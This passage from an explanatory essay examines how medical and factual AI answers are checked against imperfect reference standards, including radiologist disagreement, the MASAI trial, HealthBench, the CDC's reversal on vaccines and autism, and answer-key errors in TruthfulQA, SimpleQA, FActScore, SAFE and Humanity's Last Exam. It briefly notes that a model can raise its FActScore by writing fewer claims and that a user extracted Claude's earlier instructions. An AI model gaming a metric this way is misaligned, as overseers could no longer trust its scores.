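Some of that agreement would occur even if they weren't looking at the scans. Two people who said "positive" at random 30% of the time would agree on

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

of them. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Lim applied to fact-checkers, is therefore

κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.22/0.42 ≈ 0.52.

The two radiologists agree about as well as Lim's two fact-checking organisations did.

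A tool trained on A's labels until it matches them exactly would score 100% against A. The same tool would score 80% at a hospital that tested it against B's labels, and would miss a third of the scans B calls positive.

Neither score measures how many patients got the right diagnosis. On each of the 20 disputed scans, one radiologist must be wrong. If each is wrong on 10 of them and makes no other errors, each diagnoses 90 patients correctly. A different tool that diagnosed all 100 correctly would then score only 90% against A's labels and rank below the copy of A.

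Real radiologists can agree far more often and still have a similar kappa. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed 401,682 screenings in England in which two readers independently decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. At repeat screenings the readers agreed 97.2% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.62. Recalls are rare, so two readers who almost always say "no" will agree by chance about 93% of the time. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is the wrong measure for screening. The raw counts are easier to interpret. Of the 12,308 women the first reader wanted to recall, the second also wanted to recall 7,488, or 61%.

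Two readers can also agree and be wrong. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 5,577 of the women at repeat screenings, either then or by the end of the next screening round. Both readers had cleared 2,464 of these women. Many of the tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time, so the readers did not necessarily make an error in every case, but labels based on their judgments would have marked all 2,464 scans as healthy.

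### Biopsies, panels and later cancers

A biopsy is more direct evidence of disease than an opinion about an image, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. But doctors take biopsies only from people they already suspect of having cancer, so biopsy labels provide little information about tumours that nobody noticed. Pathologists also disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline abnormality.

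Panels of experts help with careless or random errors. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But their errors often aren't independent. Chest X-rays are the usual example, because everyone reading the same X-ray will miss what it doesn't show. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* notes that readers interpret chest X-rays inconsistently even with standard guidelines, and that there is often nothing better to check the X-rays against.

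The remaining option is to wait and see who becomes ill. A Swedish trial of breast screening called MASAI did this, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening supported by AI. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

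The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. These are the cancers that screening failed to catch, and researchers can count them without deciding which radiologist was right about an image.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
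| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. ecancer's press summary, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, credits AI with a 12% reduction, which is more than the trial showed.

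The published percentages imply that screening caught roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Although AI screening found about 80 more, there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional tumours would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some may have grown so slowly that they would never have done harm. Determining which would require counting deaths over many more years.

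Even so, MASAI is much better evidence than a high AUC, because it tested what happens to patients when radiologists use the tool, which is what a hospital needs to know. But it took nearly five years from the first patient to the final result, and developers can replace a model several times in that period.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, want medical AI in general to rely more on patients' outcomes. They argue that trainee doctors see what happens to the people they treat, while medical language models learn mostly from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Among the general-purpose medical models they surveyed, the only ones trained on real treatments together with their results were small models that process sequences of events in health records and don't use language. If developers train an AI on experts' opinions and test it against those opinions, they will struggle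 to show that it has surpassed the experts. But health records can also mislead, because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, and a carelessly trained model could learn that strong treatments kill people. Randomised trials avoid this problem but cover far fewer questions.

### HealthBench: physicians mark the chatbots

Chatbots are harder to test than mammogram tools because a medical conversation rarely has a single right answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores answers against lists of criteria instead. It has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, written with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points, so an answer might gain points for advising someone to call an ambulance or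 lose them for giving a wrong dose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 determines which criteria an answer meets.

To check this automated marker, OpenAI had physicians judge a sample of answers. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments, in which usually two physicians decided whether the same answer met the same criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they said "met" 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, which puts kappa a little under 0.4, lower than for the two radiologists in the example. OpenAI counted agreement differently and reported 55% to 75% between physicians, with agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians in the same range. So the marker is about as good as another physician, but physicians agree only modestly on these judgments.

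Borgohain and Mariathas found little evidence that the disagreement came from some physicians marking more strictly than others, or from real uncertainty in the medicine. Which physician was marking explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. But they disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. Test designers could fix some of that by supplying the missing facts, but most of the disagreement would remain, because this factor accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, but the study couldn't test this because no physician marked the same case twice.

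Other benchmarks record where physicians disagree. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell how urgently someone needs care, separates cases on which physicians agree from those on which they don't. A model can then lose marks for getting a clear case wrong without also losing them for giving the minority answer on a disputed one.

In 2026 OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, based on conversations with clinicians. *MDIA* (2026), an attempt to build a high-scoring system for it, describes how OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations to 525. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 without it, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose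 the models' weaknesses, which makes the result more impressive. But OpenAI designed the test, hired the physicians and sells the system that scored highest.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a different comparison, which did not use lists of criteria. A panel of physicians compared answers by other physicians with answers by several models, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant highest. They also found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI ran this test too, but the result is hard to attribute to a badly written answer key. By physicians' own standards, the chatbot now writes better answers than physicians do. Finding out whether people who follow those answers end up healthier would need a trial more like MASAI.

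### Tools that learn from imperfect labels

The managers who kept the brain tumour tool needed it only to improve on what they had. A tool can also be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. If a radiologist mislabels one scan in ten at random, a model trained on many thousands of scans can learn the pattern in the other nine. It would then be more accurate than the radiologist, although it would score only about 90% when tested against the same radiologist's labels. But the model will also learn any systematic error, such as always overlooking one kind of tumour.

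A hospital can reasonably adopt a tool with doubtful labels where current practice is poor and mistakes are easy to catch. For some uses, it can judge the tool without the labels. Urbanside could have measured how much sooner urgent patients got treatment with the chest triage tool, and whether any waited longer because the tool had put them at the back of the queue.

An AI tool's mistakes do little harm only if people catch them. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI support raised readers' AUC from 0.69 to 0.90, a very large improvement. The AI contradicted the reference standard in 12% of cases. Readers accepted its mistake 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm. Agreement among the readers rose from 26% to 72%, partly because they were right more often and presumably also because they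 were following the same tool. If a hospital used those readers to label scans for the next model, their high agreement would make the labels look more reliable than they were.

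## Vaccines and autism: when an official source changes its answer

Experts reading the same scan can disagree, so a developer may prefer to check medical answers against an official source. For vaccines in the United States, that source was usually the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. On 19 November 2025, the CDC reversed its published answer on whether vaccines cause autism, although the evidence had hardly changed.

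### The page before and after

Before the change, the CDC told parents on its *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies "have shown that there is no link" between vaccines and autism. It cited research on the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR), on the mercury-based preservative thimerosal, and on the total amount of antigen, the material in vaccines that provokes an immune response.

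In the rewritten *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC said the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not evidence-based" because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link and of repeating the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. It justified the change under the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish.

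The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. The CDC explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a doctor, had cast the deciding committee vote to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. According to KFF Health News, Cassidy said Kennedy had promised in return to leave such statements up. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reported that other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still stated that studies showed no link. For a time, the US government was therefore publishing both answers, in one case on the same page.

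Medical organisations rejected the change almost at once. Susan Kressly, then president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), said in a statement carried by Good Morning America that more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people had found no link. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reported in December on 31 studies published since 2010. Twenty found no association, and the committee judged that the 11 suggesting one had serious flaws. Doctors and public health advocates quoted in CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* said people could no longer trust the agency.

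### How strong the evidence is

The idea that MMR causes autism became widespread after 1998, when Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper on 12 children. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Much larger studies followed, including Madsen et al. (2002), DeStefano et al. (2013), Jain et al. (2015), Hviid et al. (2019) and Andersson et al. (2025).

| Study | Children | Comparison | Finding |
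|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen, 2002 | 537,303 in Denmark | MMR or no MMR | Autism 8% less common with MMR (32% less to 24% more) |
| DeStefano, 2013 | 1,008 in the US, 256 of them autistic | Antigen from all vaccines up to age two | No difference |
| Jain, 2015 | 95,727 in the US, all with older siblings | MMR or no MMR | No increase, even if the older sibling was autistic |
| Hviid, 2019 | 657,461 in Denmark | MMR or no MMR | Autism 7% less common with MMR (15% less to 2% more) |
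| Andersson, 2025 | About 1.2 million in Denmark | More or less aluminium from vaccines by age two | Neurodevelopmental disorders 7% less common per milligram (10% to 3% less) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. None of these studies proves that vaccines never cause autism, and no study could. Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation made this point to CBS News, saying researchers can't show "that something does not cause something else". But researchers can estimate how large an undetected effect could be. About 1% of the children in Hviid's study had an autism diagnosis, so a relative increase of 2%, the top of the range, would mean roughly two more cases in every 10,000 children. Studies have "not ruled out" an increase that small, but the same is true of almost any harm from almost any medicine.

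The CDC's better argument concerns the other vaccines that babies receive, such as DTaP (against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough) and hepatitis B. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, concluded in 2012 that the evidence on DTaP and autism was "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link. Later federal reviews left that conclusion in place. The old page made a claim about vaccines in general but relied mostly on research about MMR and thimerosal. The CDC would have been more accurate if it had said that researchers have tested MMR very thoroughly for a link to autism and some other vaccines less directly.

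But the CDC went too far in the other direction when it wrote that no studies support the safety of the infant vaccines with respect to autism. The antigen and aluminium studies both covered these vaccines. Because very few children had received none, the studies mostly compared children who had received more antigen or aluminium with children who had received less. Their evidence is therefore less direct than that of the MMR studies, but it also points against a link with autism.

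The positive evidence for a link is much weaker. The CDC mentioned one study that had found a threefold risk of autism in babies who got the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month. Its description matches a 2010 paper that a toxicology journal retracted in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism* reports that the paper relied on only 31 autism cases. (Its two authors disagreed with the retraction, but said they had never meant the paper to be the final word.)

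The CDC also took a result from the supplement to the Danish aluminium study: among children born from 2007 to 2018, each extra milligram went with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome. That study examined 50 disorders. If aluminium had no effect on any of them, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would show a statistically significant increase is

1 − 0.975^50 ≈ 72%.

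Splitting the children by year of birth creates further chances of a false positive. A result of this kind is worth checking in new data, but it is a poor reason to set aside the main finding. Kennedy had asked the journal to withdraw the whole study, and it refused, according to Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., Demanded a Vaccine Study Be Retracted*.

The CDC also objected that Danish results may not apply to American children because Denmark has a different vaccination schedule. That's a fair concern about any foreign study, but it doesn't affect the American ones. The objection also fits awkwardly with the government's later decision to move the American schedule closer to those of countries like Denmark.

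Whether vaccines cause autism is now contested in one sense, because an important institution disagrees with the others. One health secretary was enough to cause this disagreement, although the evidence was about as strong on 20 November as on the 18th.

### The childhood schedule

In January 2026 the CDC reduced its routine vaccine recommendations for children from 17 diseases to 11. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* notes that the agency did not consult the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which had made such recommendations for more than 60 years, and did not explain why. The AAP and other groups challenged the schedule in court.

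A federal judge in Boston suspended the new schedule, along with Kennedy's appointments to the committee and all the votes its new members had taken, according to KFF's *The Court's Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes*. CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy's changes to childhood vaccine policy* reports that the judge found the government had probably broken the law on how agencies make decisions. On appeal, one judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

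Donald Trump then issued his own recommendations in an executive order of 10 August, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). It recommends vaccinating all children against 11 diseases and makes rotavirus and flu vaccines a matter for parents to discuss with a doctor. It also recommends replacing MMR with three separate injections once these are available in the United States. The AAP still recommends several of the downgraded vaccines for every child, according to epocrates' *New executive order sets federal childhood vaccine recommendations* (2026).

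The order doesn't mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link after more than a year of research. The CDC changed its autism page again in July, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. But the page still described the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based, according to *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026).

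The vaccine schedule and the autism question need different reference standards. How many vaccines a country recommends depends on local disease, cost and how hard the state should press parents, so countries with the same evidence can reasonably choose differently. If a parent asks what the federal government recommends, a federal document is the right reference, because the government's decision makes the answer true, though in the summer of 2026 a chatbot would still have had to work out which document was in force. Whether vaccines cause autism, however, does not depend on what any government decides.

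### What happens to a chatbot when the page changes

A chatbot with web search typically splits pages into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question, and gives the top few to the language model. Developers often favour government sites in the ranking, with good reason. The chatbot's answer could depend on where the software split the CDC's rewritten page. One passage might contain the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" without its footnote, and another might contain only the sentence that contradicts it.

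A model that answers without searching relies on its training data, where the old answer is very common. An archived copy of the CDC's page from 2017 is titled *Vaccines Do Not Cause Autism*. The same chatbot might therefore give a less accurate answer after a search than from memory, although searching usually makes answers more accurate.

Test results can change in the same way. If an automated marker checks answers against the current CDC page, a model that answers "no link" would pass on 18 November and fail on the 20th, though neither the model nor the data in the Danish registers has changed. A developer who then trained the model to score higher would be teaching it to repeat Kennedy's position.

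Models don't have to accept the retrieved page. *Updated*, a post on the local Kansas blog Wichita Liberty, compares the two versions with research help from Anthropic's Claude and concludes that the original was accurate and the new text contradicts decades of research. This is one anecdote, and the user asked for an evaluation. A parent who asks a quick question gives the model much less reason to examine its source. A useful test would ask several models the same everyday questions, with search on and off, and supply each version of the page in turn. The differences between each model's answers would measure how far it defers to the CDC.

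### Four rules for a disputed answer

A developer could tell a model to defer to the official body, defer to scientific consensus, report the disagreement, or weigh the evidence itself. The origin of COVID-19 is a useful second case because the evidence really is incomplete. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, citing ongoing investigations.

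| Rule | Vaccines and autism | Origin of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the official body | Reversed in November 2025 if the body is the CDC | From "extremely unlikely" to have leaked from a laboratory (2021) to a leak as the "true" origin (2025) |
| Defer to scientific consensus | No link | Probably natural, but experts looked more certain in 2020 than they had reason to be |
| Report the disagreement | Accurate about the institutions, misleading about the evidence | Works well |
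| Weigh the evidence | No link for MMR, and very probably none for the others | Uncertain, and sensitive to starting assumptions |

Deferring to an official body takes little effort and is predictable, and a developer can defend it in court or to a journalist. It also gives good answers to most health questions. But it lets whoever controls the body decide the answer. On COVID-19, a joint mission of the World Health Organization and China called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely" in March 2021, although the organisation's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a leak as the true origin. A chatbot that followed the joint mission and then the White House would have gone from dismissing the theory to asserting it, while the US intelligence agencies remained divided. Choosing the World Health Organization over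 the CDC would have avoided the reversal on autism, but somebody has to make that choice, probably by looking at the evidence.

Scientific consensus is harder for one official to change, and on vaccines it is stable and correct. But a consensus can also form too early, or appear to exist when it doesn't. In February 2020, 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin of COVID-19 in a letter to *The Lancet*. One of the letter's organisers, Peter Daszak, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan laboratory under suspicion. In May 2021, 18 other scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both deserved serious investigation. In a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey of 168 experts, published in 2024, the average probability was 77% for a natural origin and 21% for a research accident. A model would follow the consensus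 accurately by reporting those figures. Replying only that "scientists say it was natural" would leave out the experts' doubt, which was Facebook's mistake.

Reporting the disagreement suits COVID-19. On autism, a model following this rule might write, "The CDC says a link has not been ruled out, while paediatricians say there is none." Both halves are true, but a parent would probably think the evidence is about even. This is false balance, giving two positions similar weight when the evidence strongly favours one. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested its effect on beliefs about vaccines and autism in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), an experiment with 327 people. Those who read a news article giving both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than those who read only the case against a link.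 Stating how many experts take each position may not prevent this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler found that quoting one expert from each side gave people a less clear view of the consensus even when he also told them those numbers.

If one dissenting institution is enough to make a model present a question as open, the rule also lets a government, or a company with a research budget, make any question look open by creating a disagreement.

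The remaining option is to weigh the evidence directly. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance that MMR raises the risk of autism by 20%, and a 90% chance that it has no effect. Hviid's result is about a million times more probable if there is no effect than if there is a 20% increase, so the chance of harm would fall to about one in nine million.

Nobody should be that confident, because the calculation assumes the study has no hidden bias. If there is a 1% chance the study is worthless, the chance of harm can't fall much below one in a thousand, however many children were in it. Studies in other countries with other designs lower the chance of harm further, since they are unlikely to share the same bias. Most of the remaining doubt is about how far to trust the researchers' methods, which is a matter of judgement that a formula can't settle.

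Any conclusion about the origin of COVID-19 depends almost entirely on judgement, and careful people can weigh the evidence quite differently. The earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, which favours a natural origin. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, the city has a major laboratory for bat coronaviruses, and China has withheld data.

Direct weighing also has practical weaknesses. Before May 2026, a model might have counted the hepatitis B paper as a respectable peer-reviewed study. Users can't easily check how a model weighed 50 papers, and a developer with a preferred answer could influence the weighing in training, which would be harder to notice than a rewritten web page. When a model defers to outsiders, people can at least see who they are.

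The best answer on autism probably combines the rules and puts the evidence first. A model could tell a parent that studies of more than a million children have found no link with MMR, and that research on some other infant vaccines is less direct but hasn't shown one either. It could add that the CDC changed its page in 2025 under a health secretary who had long criticised vaccines, and that the AAP and the World Health Organization reject the change. The parent would learn about the dispute without thinking the scientific evidence is closely balanced. The same approach would give a much less certain answer on COVID-19.

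### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules close to this combination. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to "fairly describe significant views" and to give more weight to those with better evidence. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks for balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. It adds that this doesn't excuse "false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths", and that Claude should generally speak plainly where the evidence is clear. An earlier version, which a user extracted from a Claude model in late 2025, applied more directly to the CDC's situation because it asked Claude to match its confidence to the evidence even where that conflicted with the positions of official scientific or government bodies.

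These rules would prevent the evenly split answer on autism, provided the model correctly treats the evidence as clear. Anthropic's example of clear evidence is the roundness of the Earth, which is little help with harder cases. In February 2021 Facebook's staff presumably thought the evidence on COVID-19 was clear enough. The model has to classify the evidence on each question as clear or not, and its developer shapes that classification through training, unless a government takes control of it by contract or by law.

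## Factuality benchmarks and their answer keys

Developers use benchmarks to find out whether training has made a model more accurate. On HealthBench, physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. The best-known factuality benchmarks avoid most such disagreement by using only questions with definite answers, which leaves out much of what people argue about. Even so, many of the answer keys contain errors, and the usual scoring method rewards models for guessing.

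### Questions with one undisputed answer

For an early benchmark, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The question about the smashed mirror is one of them. Others ask whether coughing can stop a heart attack and which relatives Californians may not marry. (They may marry their first cousins.)

TruthfulQA's standard is literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false regardless of what astrologers believe. Lin and colleagues likened this standard to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, and judged the models' answers themselves. They also trained a version of GPT-3 to mark answers, which matched their verdicts 90% to 96% of the time. "No comment" counts as truthful because it states nothing false, so they recorded separately whether an answer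 was informative. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. Two outsiders' answers conflicted with 6% to 7% of the key, though some of these conflicts were probably due to the outsiders' own mistakes. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the best models scored too high on TruthfulQA for it to be of much use in comparing them.

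OpenAI's SimpleQA tests obscure facts instead of misconceptions. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the benchmark was built. A paid trainer wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a source. If four responses from OpenAI's models were all correct, the trainer had to write a different question. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched, the sources came from at least two websites, and the second trainer confirmed that it had a single, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. This left 4,326 questions. ChatGPT grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers read 300 of its grades and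 disagreed with two.

A third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions as a check. After excluding mistakes by the trainer and the marker, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015.

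Haas and colleagues at Google found more problems with SimpleQA. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and its marking rules counted a model as wrong if it said that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, because the key gave 2,111,578. They added acceptable ranges for numbers and cut the set to 1,000 questions. Most of the questions they removed were near-duplicates, unbalanced the mix of topics, or relied on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their pages. But when 1,218 questions remained, they checked them against other sources and dropped 145, or 12%, as ambiguous, unsupported or in conflict with another source.

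Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified in September 2025 with a score of 55.6 out of 100, and two months later Google reported 72.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models answered from memory. With web search, models get nearly everything right, so the benchmark indicates little about the accuracy of a chatbot that searches.

SimpleQA could not include the question of whether minimum wage laws reduce employment, because the second trainer would have to confirm that the answer was indisputable. A test built by the same rules today might also exclude "Do vaccines cause autism?", since the CDC and the World Health Organization give different answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a newer set of tests from Google, has a similar section limited to stable facts that Wikipedia supports. These rules are reasonable for measuring a model's factual recall, but a high score isn't evidence that the model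 handles contested questions well. Political questions are mostly left to separate tests of slant.

### Long answers, claim by claim

People usually want more than a single fact from a chatbot, so *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the accuracy of longer answers. The researchers asked models for biographies and split each one into short statements containing a single piece of information. Annotators then checked whether Wikipedia supported each statement. The score is the percentage of statements it supports, so a biography with 24 supported statements out of 30 scores 80%. On biographies of 183 people, ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 71%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automated version. Its best variants came within about two percentage points of the human scores, although they were less reliable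 on individual statements.

Min and colleagues argued that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source its readers trust, and they didn't set out to measure truth in general. They chose biographies because their method assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a claim. They wrote that the method isn't suitable for debatable matters.

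Even in biographies, a true claim can be marked unsupported because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. When the researchers re-examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, they classed seven as contradicting the page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention something. One of the seven was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which may well be true. A model can also raise its score by writing less, since an answer with only five safe claims would get 100%.

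SAFE, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with a web search. A language model splits the answer into claims, searches Google for each one and decides whether the results support it, as *SAGE* (2025) explains. DeepMind supplied 2,280 prompts on 38 topics to go with it, and a formula that penalises short answers. If an answer has S supported claims out of N, and the tester thinks a good answer should contain K, then

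precision P = S/N, recall R = S/K (at most 1), and score = 2PR/(P + R).

With K = 40, an answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.125, and scores 22%. An answer with 32 supported claims out of 40 scores 80%. The tester chooses K, and a larger K favours models that write at length.

DeepMind compared SAFE with the crowdsourced annotators who had marked biographies for FActScore. The two agreed on 72% of claims, and SAFE prevailed in 76% of 100 disagreements picked at random, according to the summary in *MAD-Fact* (2025). If that sample is typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about

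0.28 × 0.76 ≈ 21%

of all claims. This doesn't show that people are poor at checking facts. The annotators had only Wikipedia, while SAFE had Google, and the researchers who settled the disagreements worked on SAFE. More interestingly, pairs of FActScore annotators had agreed with each other 88% to 96% of the time. Two people who look at the same Wikipedia page will tend to make the same mistake if the page is incomplete.

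SAFE makes mistakes of its own because it reads only the short extracts on Google's results page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive extracts led SAFE to accept the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A rival checker that reads search results more carefully agreed with human labels more often than SAFE. The choice of source seems to matter more for unsupported claims than for supported ones. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia, the number of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's count, compared with 0.82 for unsupported claims.

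### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from experts around the world. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its AI agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer in the key was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of atoms of this synthetic element, and it may not be a gas.

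The exam's organisers had reviewers spend only a few minutes on each question and didn't require them to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers responded to the audit with their own. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when only one reviewer checked each question. The organisers also promised an updated version of the exam called HLE-Rolling.

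Careless reviewing is only part of the explanation. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model will "fail" nearly every question whose key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have wrong keys and that the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps all of the 5%, but only a fifth of the sound 95%, which is 19%. The share of accepted questions with wrong keys is then

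0.05/(0.05 + 0.19) ≈ 21%.

If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, the share would be 51%. So as models improve, errors make up a larger share of the questions that the same filter lets through. Google's team had been favouring questions that models got wrong, which may also be why it rejected 12% of its remaining SimpleQA questions when OpenAI had estimated 3%.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba had outside experts examine every question in the exam, compared each key with eight attempts by each of several models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and labelled 689 uncertain. Many of the repairs concerned the wording or the accompanying explanation rather than the key. One wrong key concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each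 word. If the same model plays both parts, it should accept every word, so the right answer is 1. The question's writer had answered "less than 1", reasoning that computer chips round numbers slightly differently.

With Zhai and colleagues' corrections, seven models scored about 8 to 12 percentage points higher overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, but the one in this comparison gained no more than its rivals.

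The most drastic revision concerns physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigated why models scored low on physics benchmarks when they were helping to settle long-standing conjectures in mathematics. Physicists, most of them at Yale, examined the 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts had been marked wrong. They attributed the failures to a defective question or answer key in 86 cases, the automated marker in four, and the model in eight.

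After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on these physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but nearly all of the increase comes from dropping 86 questions. The model was marked correct on about 96 of the original 202 questions, and on about 91 of the 116 that remained. The physicists also examined only questions that the model had failed, so they would have missed any wrong key that its answer matched. CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of solids and liquids, offers a better comparison because the experts examined all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

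Automated markers can be badly wrong even when the key is right. In PHYBench, another of the physics tests, the key gave the tension in a rope as (√6/18)P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same number, but got zero because the marker was comparing how the two formulas were written.

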